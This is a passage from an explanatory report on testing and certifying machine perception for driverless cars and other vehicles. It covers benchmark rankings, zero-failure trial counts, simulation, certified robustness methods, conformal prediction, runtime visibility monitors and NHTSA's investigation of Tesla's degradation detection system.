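When only the test images changed, the top five methods remained the top five, and the rank correlation across all ten was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. In the last column, where the training images changed too, the order largely reversed, with a correlation of about −0.7. The method that ranked first on SAMPLE fell to ninth, and adversarial training rose from eighth to first. The scores in that column are close together, but the order was much the same in a version of the test where the scores were more spread out.

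Benchmark rankings can also depend on training details. Shaya's ordinary network beat SARATR-X 22.8% to 16.8% in new scenes, while SARATR-X led 19.5% to 16.5% in the official ATRNet-STAR results. A developer can reasonably use a benchmark to choose models for a field trial, provided the models keep the training they had in the benchmark.

As with synthetic fog, a correct ranking is not enough for certification. The methods ranked in almost the same order on the original SAMPLE test as on the harder one, but the top method on the original test misidentified more than half of the vehicles on the harder one.

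### Checks that expose a weak benchmark

A tester can find out how much a benchmark depends on background by masking the objects. Shaya's version requires training one extra network on images without the object and another on the object alone. The mask must be the same size in every image, or its size will reveal the type of vehicle. Its position can also provide clues, so Shaya trained a further network on the mask's outline alone. That network scored 5.2%, about twice the rate of random guessing and far below the 63.3% scored by the network trained on backgrounds.

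To learn whether a finished model uses the background, the tester has to mask the objects without retraining the model. For a pedestrian detector, the tester paints people out of the test images and counts how often the detector still reports someone there. The gap should be filled with nearby road or pavement, because a blank patch is also an unfamiliar input. The opposite test is to put the same person in front of several backgrounds. A detector may reasonably be more likely to report a person at a crossing, but it shouldn't report one when the crossing is empty.

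The next check is to split the same data twice, once at random and once by site and date, and compare the scores. A large difference means that the random split leaks information between the training and test sets or that the model depends on local conditions, and in either case the random-split score cannot justify approval. The comparison works only if each class appears at several sites. If every ambulance in the dataset was recorded outside one hospital, a model could learn to recognise the hospital instead, and a split by site would put all the ambulances in just one of the two sets.

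Developers should also predict the results of a field trial beforehand. They might write down that recall for adults at a new site will be 88 to 93% by day and 75 to 85% at night, and give their reasons. Shaya's results could support such a prediction for radar, since accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points for every 15° between the test angle and the nearest training angle. With those results, a developer could have warned the Air Force that a nearly vertical view would cause trouble.

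The certifier should keep the predictions and compare them with the results over several trials. If the developers give ranges that they expect to be right 90% of the time, about nine results in ten should fall inside them. A result above the range is also a warning. If the developers predicted at most 85% at night and the trial gives 96%, the site may have been easier than they thought, for example because of unrecorded street lighting, and the model may do much worse on a dark road.

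## How much testing is enough, and what a mathematical guarantee covers

A field trial can show that a developer's prediction is wrong only if it includes the conditions where the model fails, and repeats them often enough for the failure to appear. Certifiers therefore have to ask which conditions the testers tried and how many separate trials they ran in each.

### Covering combinations of conditions

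Suppose a tester varies ten factors, such as rain, the height of the sun and dirt on the lens, and tests each at four levels. Trying every combination would take 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, runs. At one minute per run, that is about two years of continuous testing.

A less demanding aim is to try every pair of levels from different factors. Rain and dirt have four levels each, which makes 16 joint settings, so the tester needs at least 16 runs. Each run also tries one joint setting for each of the other 44 pairs of factors. The minimum for ten factors is a little higher than 16, because 16 runs can cover every pair for at most five factors with four levels. Software can find a set of about 30 runs that covers every pair for all ten factors.

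Pairwise testing can miss any failure that occurs only when three factors combine. Suppose a detector misses people only in heavy rain with a low sun and a dirty lens. Three factors with four settings each have 64 combinations, and 30 runs can include at most 30 of them. The test set might include heavy rain with a low sun, a low sun with a dirty lens, and heavy rain with a dirty lens in three separate runs, and the detector would pass all three. Testing every combination of settings for any three factors takes at least 64 runs, and for any four factors at least 256.

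Real lists of conditions have more levels than this. Shahbeigi and colleagues drew up grids of camera faults, the two largest of which contain 108 and 72 situations. Testing every pairing of situations from just these two grids takes 108 × 72, or 7,776, runs. The team leaves picking out the most critical situations to future work.

A combination also counts as covered after a single run. A detector that misses 5% of people in heavy rain has a 95% chance of passing one run in those conditions, so a detector can have a high miss rate even when the coverage table is complete.

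### The zero-failure rule

A short calculation gives the number of trials needed in each condition. Let p be the probability that the detector fails in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the probability of the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that a detector with failure rate p would pass with a probability of at most 5%:

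(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the answer is always close to 3/p, so a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many trials.

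The 95% describes the test, which a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass at most 5% of the time. Good detectors often fail it too. A detector with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, gets through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 does so 74% of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a detector with a failure rate well below the limit.

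### Why video frames are not separate trials

If a detector finds a person in one video frame, it will probably find the same person a tenth of a second later, so counting each frame as a separate trial overstates the amount of testing. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second for five minutes, and the 3,000 frames show 50 people, each for six seconds. A developer whose detector found the people in every frame might claim a miss rate below one in a thousand, but has something closer to 50 trials than 3,000. With 50 trials and no misses, the developer can use the formula to rule out only miss rates above about 6%.

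Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the usual practical argument for treating tests as independent: demands on the software are rare, and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Nothing resets between one video frame and the next, so testers should count each encounter with a person as one trial. They should define a failure by its consequence, such as finding the person too late to brake. Encounters can still depend on each other if they all took place on the same foggy morning.

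Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how confident a cautious assessor could be that a classifier fails less than once in a hundred decisions. As decisions without failure accumulated, confidence rose at first, but it eventually fell towards zero in every case where the assessor had some doubt about independence. A very long run without failure can also happen because the car stayed in easy conditions, so an extra hour on the same road may add very little. The tester would do better to move to another road on another day.

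### What one failure or one update costs

A tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. The tester has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If the tester starts with the shorter test and extends it only when a failure appears, a detector that fails once in a thousand trials passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

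Salako and Muhammad found that a failure can require far more additional testing, depending on what the assessor knows about it. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the software met its design target, and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In their example, a safety monitor in a driverless car makes about 900 billion correct classifications, then one error. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred needs roughly 10 billion more correct classifications to regain 95% confidence. One who knows whether it was a miss or a false alarm needs about 10 trillion more. At ten classifications a second, one car would have to drive for about 32 years in the first case and 32,000 years in the second.

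Knowing whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm can make the assessor more cautious. A good monitor might almost never make one of these two kinds of error, so if that kind appears, it is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who doesn't know which kind occurred can't draw this conclusion and ends up too optimistic. If the assessor has no evidence for a minimum rate of each kind, no amount of further driving restores the assessor's confidence. These are worst-case calculations with illustrative targets, but they give developers a good reason to log which kind of error each failure was.

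Salako and Muhammad also limit their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so on the strictest view, the count of trials restarts at zero with each new version. Testers can cheaply run the new version on old recordings, but it may have been trained on them.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative Bayesian framework for justifying the reuse of some of the old evidence. Any such method needs an argument that the change did not make the model worse, and for a neural network, making that argument requires tests. Salako and Muhammad describe another approach from earlier research, in which a developer releases the system to a small fleet and enlarges the fleet as safe operation accumulates.

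### Road miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence. The times assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

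| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Such a fleet covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer updates the software monthly and the count restarts with each update, the fleet never reaches the 3.9 million miles needed for even the easiest claim about injuries.

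*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but the objection barely applies to these figures. The 275 million miles come from the zero-failure formula, which doesn't use a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock use one for the larger totals, but only where they expect more than 30 failures, and a fleet that drove 11 billion miles at the assumed rate would have about 99 deaths.

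A more important limit is that the estimates concern a whole car, averaged over all its driving. A fleet could complete 275 million miles on sunny motorways without a death and provide almost no evidence about how safely it drives around children at night. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car is safe. They recommended adding simulation and other methods, but warned that some uncertainty would remain.

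### Simulating rare dangers

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving, so simply moving the test into a computer wastes most of the runs. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate over n tests is

(1/n) · Σ C(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

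where C(xᵢ) is the probability of a crash in test i, or simply 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one in 10,000 real journeys, and the simulator makes this happen in half its tests. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a crash. If 1,000 tests produce 40 such crashes and no others, the estimated rate is 40 × 0.0002/1,000, or eight crashes per million journeys.

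In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. Most of the simulated vehicles behave normally, but at selected moments one makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability learned by a neural network. They trained this network only on moments when a crash was possible, because the other moments had obscured the useful information. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

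| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the short highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 300, compared with one in six million for ordinary traffic. After the correction, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and the share of each crash type.

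The saving depends on P(x), the description of real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as in the simulator's data, their contribution to the estimate is half what it should be, however many tests the team runs. A danger the simulator can't produce adds nothing to the estimate. Feng and colleagues modelled roads and moving vehicles, and left weather to later work. The other vehicles were virtual even on the test tracks, so the real car's sensors had no physical vehicle to detect. The study therefore provides strong evidence about a way to test driving decisions, but very little about missed detections in fog.

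*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) comes closer to perception. The researchers tested a commercial self-driving lorry system in simulation. Another vehicle cut in while noise distorted the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two search methods found rare failures where plain random testing found none. A certifier would still need to know whether the lorry's real sensors produce errors of that size and pattern, and how often.

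More detailed simulators don't automatically solve this. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that studies have not established that more simulator detail always leads to more reliable conclusions. It proposes asking how much detail is enough for simulated and physical tests to support the same decision, such as a pass or a fail. This standard is useful to certifiers because it requires independent physical measurements, which a developer can collect for one defined class of scenarios at a time.

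### Randomized smoothing

Tests can only sample the changes that an opponent might make to an image, whereas a mathematical certificate covers every change within a stated limit. Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a certificate. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs an ordinary image classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label.

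The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the highest probability for any other label. No change to the original image can alter the vote if its length is less than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

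The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the altered version. If the change is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't differ much. In the worst case, a change of length d reduces the winner's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With only two labels, the winner keeps more than half the votes as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula above with p_B = 1 − p_A.

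With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each of them by 0.1 is a change of length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, which is more than 30 times the certified radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is also outside the radius. The certificate covers a change of 0.0025 to every value, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

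More noise would extend the radius, but covering a length of 39 with the same votes would take a σ of about 17. Noise many times larger than the range from black to white would leave nothing of the image.

The software has to estimate p_A from a sample of votes, and the zero-failure rule applies here too. If 2,995 noisy copies all get the label "person", the tester has 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.999, which gives a radius of about 1.5. These trials really are independent, because the software draws new noise for each copy. But a car that certified ten frames a second this way would have to run its network about 30,000 times a second.

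In *AUTO-ART*, a preprint on robustness testing, Talluri (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method. In 2019 they used it to certify correct labels for 49% of the ImageNet test images against changes of length up to 0.5. It matters that these labels were correct, because the method guarantees only that a label stays the same. If the classifier labels a child as a litter bin in 99% of the noisy copies, the formula certifies the wrong label.

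Detectors need a different version because they return boxes. In 2020, Chiang, Curry and colleagues replaced the vote with the median, or middle value, of each box coordinate across all the noisy copies. For a change of length σ, the median position of an edge must stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles of its positions in the noisy copies. If those percentiles are at pixels 310 and 322, the certified edge can move only within those 12 pixels. The software must first match up boxes from thousands of noisy copies. If a person gets no box in most of them, there is no useful position to certify.

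### Certificates for brightness, rotation and fog

Smoothing can cover much larger changes if the randomness applies to one condition, such as brightness, instead of to every colour value separately. If each copy of the image gets a single random brightness shift, a brightness change of 0.1 has a length of 0.1 instead of 39. With σ = 0.1 and votes of 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.23, so the certificate covers that change, provided that no colour value reaches the end of its scale. But the certificate no longer covers a change to only one part of the image.

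A 2021 method called TSS applies this idea to blur, brightness, rotation and several other changes. Rotation is harder than brightness because the software has to fill in new pixels after every turn. Two small rotations therefore don't produce quite the same image as one large one, and the proof has to allow for the difference. TSS certified correct labels for 30.4% of ImageNet test images under any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. A detector would need more than a proof that the label stays correct, because the correct boxes rotate with the image.

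For fog, a common formula gives the colour of each pixel as

J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd)),

where J is the colour in clear air, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the surface and β the density of the fog. Adding fog twice gives the same result as adding it once with the two densities summed. Developers could therefore smooth over β and certify a range of densities. The certificate would hold for perfectly even fog, drawn by this formula over a scene with known distances. Real fog drifts in patches and scatters headlights. Synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog even in ordinary tests, so a proof about it can't replace a test in real fog.

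### Certified patch defences

A printed patch can change the pixels it covers completely, so the total change is far larger than any useful smoothing radius. Certified patch defences rely instead on the patch covering only a small part of the image. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, covers up part of the image and checks whether the answer changes. For an image 224 pixels wide and a square patch up to 32 pixels wide, it needs 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide and placed 33 pixels apart. At least one mask hides the patch completely, wherever it is.

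The classifier labels all 36 masked images. If the labels all match, the software returns that label. If they differ, the software takes each image with a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every mask in turn. If one of these images keeps its label under every second mask, the software returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The developers proved that the final label is correct if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. They certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

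The proof assumes a single patch no larger than the stated size. On a road, the patch's apparent size depends on its distance from the camera. In the camera images that Feifel and colleagues used, a poster one metre wide would be about 112 pixels wide at 22 metres. If the whole image had two million pixels, a 2% patch would be 200 pixels wide, and the poster would exceed that once the car was within about 12 metres. A certifier would have to convert the pixel limit into a poster size and a distance before using it in an approval.

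ObjectSeeker, from the same research group, extends masking to object detectors. It runs the detector on many partly masked images and keeps the objects that appear in any of them. A patch can't hide a person if at least one mask removes the patch and leaves enough of the person visible. This is much harder to guarantee when the patch is on the person's clothing, because the mask then hides part of the person too. The certificate covers only attacks that hide objects. An opponent may still be able to make the detector report an object that isn't there, which matters more for a weapon than for a car.

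Even when a proof method is correct, a bug in the software that implements it can produce a false guarantee. Talluri reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Certifiers should therefore test the verification program on cases with known answers, including networks it should reject.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for turning past errors into a margin that will cover a chosen share of future ones. Suppose a developer has 199 labelled images of people that the detector has never seen. For each one, the developer measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted box, in pixels. To cover 95% of new cases, the developer sorts these errors and takes the one at position

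(199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190.

If the 190th smallest error is 12 pixels, the software enlarges every new box by 12 pixels on each side. The enlarged box has at least a 95% chance of containing the whole person. This works with any detector and any pattern of errors, because a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200 errors.

The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. Night images are not exchangeable with daytime images, and the threshold that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days did not keep misses within its limit at night. Video frames are also a problem, because 199 frames of the same few people provide far less information than frames of 199 different people.

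The 95% is also an average. If 3% of the people are children, the method could cover 96.1% of adults and only 60% of children and still reach 95% overall. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but to claim 99.9% coverage they need at least 999 examples from each group. The true coverage also depends on which examples are in the calibration set. With 199 examples, it typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points around 95%.

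A missed person has no box to enlarge. Developers can deal with this by using a related method, conformal risk control, to set the decision threshold. It limits the average miss rate on new images to a chosen value α. With n calibration images, the developer lowers the threshold until the average miss rate r on those images satisfies

(n · r + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For 999 images and a limit of 2%, r must be 1.9% or less. If the network produces no box at all for 3% of people, no threshold satisfies the limit. In 2025, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues extended this approach to full object detection. Their method first chooses which boxes to keep, then sets their margins and possible labels, limiting the average error at each step. It still relies on exchangeability, so it offers no protection against an opponent who changes what the camera sees.

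### When an opponent chooses the conditions

An opponent can wait for the condition in which a detector does worst, and the average failure rate only weakly limits the failure rate in that condition. If a detector misses 0.1% of people overall, and 1% of encounters happen in rain with a low sun, it could miss up to 10% of people in those encounters. If only 0.1% of encounters happen in that condition, the detector could miss everyone in them.

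The table applies the zero-failure rule to invented results from 10,000 independent encounters in which the detector missed nobody.

| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Light rain | 900 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Low sun | 90 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Light rain and low sun | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| All together | 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% |

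The last row is a fair summary for ordinary traffic in the same mix of conditions. The relevant figure against an opponent is 26%. A certifier should therefore ask for the results and the number of trials in each condition, with the worst condition shown prominently. The certifier can then require more trials in that condition or exclude it from the approved use.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand in each of 20 conditions takes 20 × 2,995, or 59,900, trials without a failure. If the detector's failure rate exceeds that limit in even one condition, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good detectors will usually fail too. One that misses one person in 10,000 in every condition would pass all 20 tests only about once in 400 attempts, so a practical plan would allow a few failures and use more trials.

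An opponent can also create conditions that no tester has listed. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Some models had improved on average, but accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. Talluri's own tests, which used only a few mathematically defined types of change, showed a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

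In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) recommend that testers of military systems move away from a fixed list of attacks and measure how quickly opponents can find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can counter them. Suppose a red team needs five days to find a pattern that hides a truck from each new version of a model, and the developer needs 20 days to retrain the model, repeat the trials and send out the update. The model is then open to a known attack for 20 days out of every 25, even if every version passes its tests.

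## Detecting during use that the sensors cannot be trusted

Even a well-tested model will at some point meet thicker fog than any of its trials included, or a pattern that its developer has not yet countered. The vehicle then has to detect the problem while it is moving. It does this with a runtime monitor, which checks whether the model's output can be trusted and, if not, triggers a fallback such as slowing down.

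### From a sensor check to a fallback

A car with a forward camera and a radar might have a monitor that runs ten times a second. The monitor first checks whether the sensors are working. It confirms that each camera frame arrived on time and compares it with the previous one. Two frames from a working camera are almost never identical, because the sensor adds a little noise, so an exact repeat suggests that the picture has frozen. The monitor also checks for dead pixels and confirms that radar data is still arriving.

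It then estimates image quality. Low contrast and missing edges suggest fog, and a large patch of pure white suggests glare. Both signs can have harmless causes, such as a concrete wall or a white lorry that fills the view. Taylor and colleagues found that fog is especially hard to recognise this way. Some developers add an out-of-distribution score at this stage, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

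Next, the monitor checks whether its sources disagree. If the radar reports a vehicle 50 metres ahead and the camera model reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor can also compare the camera with a map. If the map shows a large sign 80 metres away and the detector doesn't find it until 40 metres, the camera's view is probably poor. The monitor can compare frames over time too. If a pedestrian disappears from the detections in the middle of the road, the detector has probably missed them. None of these comparisons shows which source is wrong, so the safe response is usually to act on whichever one reports an obstacle.

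A decision rule turns the results into an action. A simple rule raises an alarm when any check fails for five frames in a row. Waiting for five frames prevents many false alarms, but it takes half a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 15 metres. The rule also needs separate limits for entering and leaving the degraded state. If the car slows when the estimated visibility drops below 80 metres and speeds up again only above 100 metres, it won't keep switching between the two states in patchy fog.

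The last two steps are the warning, which tells a driver or operator what is wrong, and the fallback, which is the machine's response to the problem. A monitor that completes every step correctly still fails if it finishes too late.

### The risk-coverage curve

A monitor can usually make the remaining errors rarer by declining more cases. The risk-coverage curve shows how much each extra refusal gains. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. If the monitor gives each case x a trust score g(x), and the system handles only cases that score at least t, then

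coverage(t) = (cases with g(x) ≥ t) / (all cases)

risk(t) = (errors among cases with g(x) ≥ t) / (cases with g(x) ≥ t).

Raising t step by step traces the curve. The table gives four points on it, using invented results for 1,000 encounters with pedestrians.

| Threshold | Handled | Declined | Misses among those handled | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
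| Low | 900 | 100 | 18 | 90% | 2% |
| Medium | 700 | 300 | 7 | 70% | 1% |
| High | 500 | 500 | 4 | 50% | 0.8% |

The first 100 refusals remove 32 misses, but the last 200 remove only three. In the four misses that remain, the monitor gave a high score to a wrong result, and a stricter threshold does little about them. A monitor that refused cases at random would leave the risk at 5% at every level of coverage. A perfect monitor would refuse exactly the 50 misses and reach zero risk at 95% coverage.

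In the radar study by Rainey and colleagues, refusing every flagged image would have reduced the most accurate network's coverage from 100% to 68% and its risk from about 13% to about 8%.

A single coverage figure also doesn't show which cases the system declines. If all of the first 100 refusals in the table happened in fog, 90% coverage would mean the vehicle drives normally in clear weather and never in fog. That might suit a taxi company in a dry city, but a shuttle in a foggy valley would be out of service for much of the autumn.

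The curve also does not account for when alerts arrive unless the tester builds that in. The formula counts a case as declined even if the alert came half a second before a collision, too late for anyone to act. The tester should count a case as declined only if the alert came early enough for the fallback to work.

### How early is early enough

Suppose fog prevents a car from detecting a stationary obstacle until it is 60 metres away. The car continues at speed v for a reaction time t and then brakes at a constant rate a, so it stops after

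v·t + v²/(2a).

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 60 metres when v² + 18v − 720 = 0, which gives a speed v of about 19.3 metres per second, or 69 km/h. A car at 30 metres per second would need 120 metres to stop. It would travel 45 metres before the brakes came on and hit the obstacle still travelling at about 27 metres per second.

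The table shows how the highest safe speed changes with the delay and the detection distance.

| Delay before braking | Obstacle detectable at 60 m | Obstacle detectable at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 1.5 seconds | 19.3 m/s (69 km/h) | 12.0 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 4 seconds | 12.0 m/s (43 km/h) | 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) |

A reaction time of half a second might be realistic for a computer that brakes by itself, and four seconds for a driver who was looking elsewhere and first has to work out what is happening. Fog often also wets the road. If the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed with 60 metres to stop and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds falls to 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h.

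These limits apply before any obstacle is in sight. The monitor therefore has to estimate how far away the detector could find an obstacle on a road that may be empty. A detector can give much the same output for an empty road as for one it can't see properly. The farthest visible lane marking gives some indication of the detection distance, as does the distance at which the camera confirms vehicles the radar has already found.

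Slowing down also takes time. A car braking firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 3.6 seconds and 88 metres to slow from 30 to 19.3 metres per second. If a fog bank has a sharp edge, the monitor has to detect it at least 88 metres ahead, plus another 30 metres for each second its checks take. Otherwise the car enters the fog too fast to stop for an obstacle that may be inside.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

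The best-documented public case of a disputed monitor concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which drives the car while a human supervises. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.4 million Teslas. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian.

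By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. A second NHTSA document with the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the suspected problem as a failure of the "degradation detection system" to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla developed this runtime monitor when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone.

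In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. With a one-second warning, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, as in the example above, would hit the obstacle at full speed.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and it would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also said that the available data raised concerns about both the original and updated versions, and that it would examine six more recent incidents.

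According to NHTSA, Tesla also described a different remedy in an April 2025 call with investors, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. If so, it could recover detail lost in processing, but not from pixels the sun had saturated. It should help less in fog and dust, which the investigation also covers, because they scatter light before it reaches the camera.

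We can't tell from nine crashes how often the monitor fails. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks some may be missing from the count. Senator Markey's office added in a 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. More importantly, the list contains only crashes, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver took over.

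The investigation does not establish a defect, and NHTSA still calls the problem an "alleged defect". The upgrade to an engineering analysis matters because NHTSA must complete one before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). By early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall, a defect finding or a decision to close the case.

### Questions that a monitor's developer should be able to answer

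In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them would be just as useful for any vehicle with a runtime monitor. The table groups the main ones.

| Subject | What NHTSA asked for |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Time from when the obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it |
| Decision | Time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage |
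| Alert | Time from first detection of the condition to the alert |
| Handover | Time from the alert to disengagement, and any braking or steering by the car before then |
| Distance | Farthest distances for detecting and for classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| Accuracy | Correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and missed conditions, with the threshold used |
| Blind spots | Conditions that the system cannot recognise at all |

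Suppose a monitor takes two seconds to recognise a dust cloud and half a second more to alert the driver, who takes another 1.5 seconds to start braking. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 120 metres before it starts to slow. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far ahead the monitor can recognise dust and how close the car must be to an obstacle in the dust before the detector finds it. An assessor cannot do this calculation if the developer supplies only an accuracy figure for the monitor.

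NHTSA asked for the distances at stated levels of severity, measured, for example, by visibility range or fog density. It also separated detection from classification, because a detector may detect an object ahead well before it can classify it. The detection distance is often enough for braking.

NHTSA has asked Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what tests it ran. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is a false alarm, but a driver watching the road may miss it. The agency also quoted public statements, including Elon Musk's reply of "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes that may take longer to act on a warning.

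In another request, NHTSA asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether these changes made the system miss more real hazards, which amounts to asking how Tesla moved along the risk-coverage curve. On the day it sent the list, NHTSA also closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected slowdowns, covering 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. The visibility monitor may not have caused those slowdowns, but the two decisions suggest that NHTSA considers a late warning more dangerous than an unnecessary slowdown.

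Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for the request about false braking because Tesla needed more time to find its studies of whether the changes had worked. The answers may never be made public. A year earlier, Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of another response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

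### Fallbacks for a car, an aircraft and a weapon

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something safer to do, and the options differ greatly between uses.

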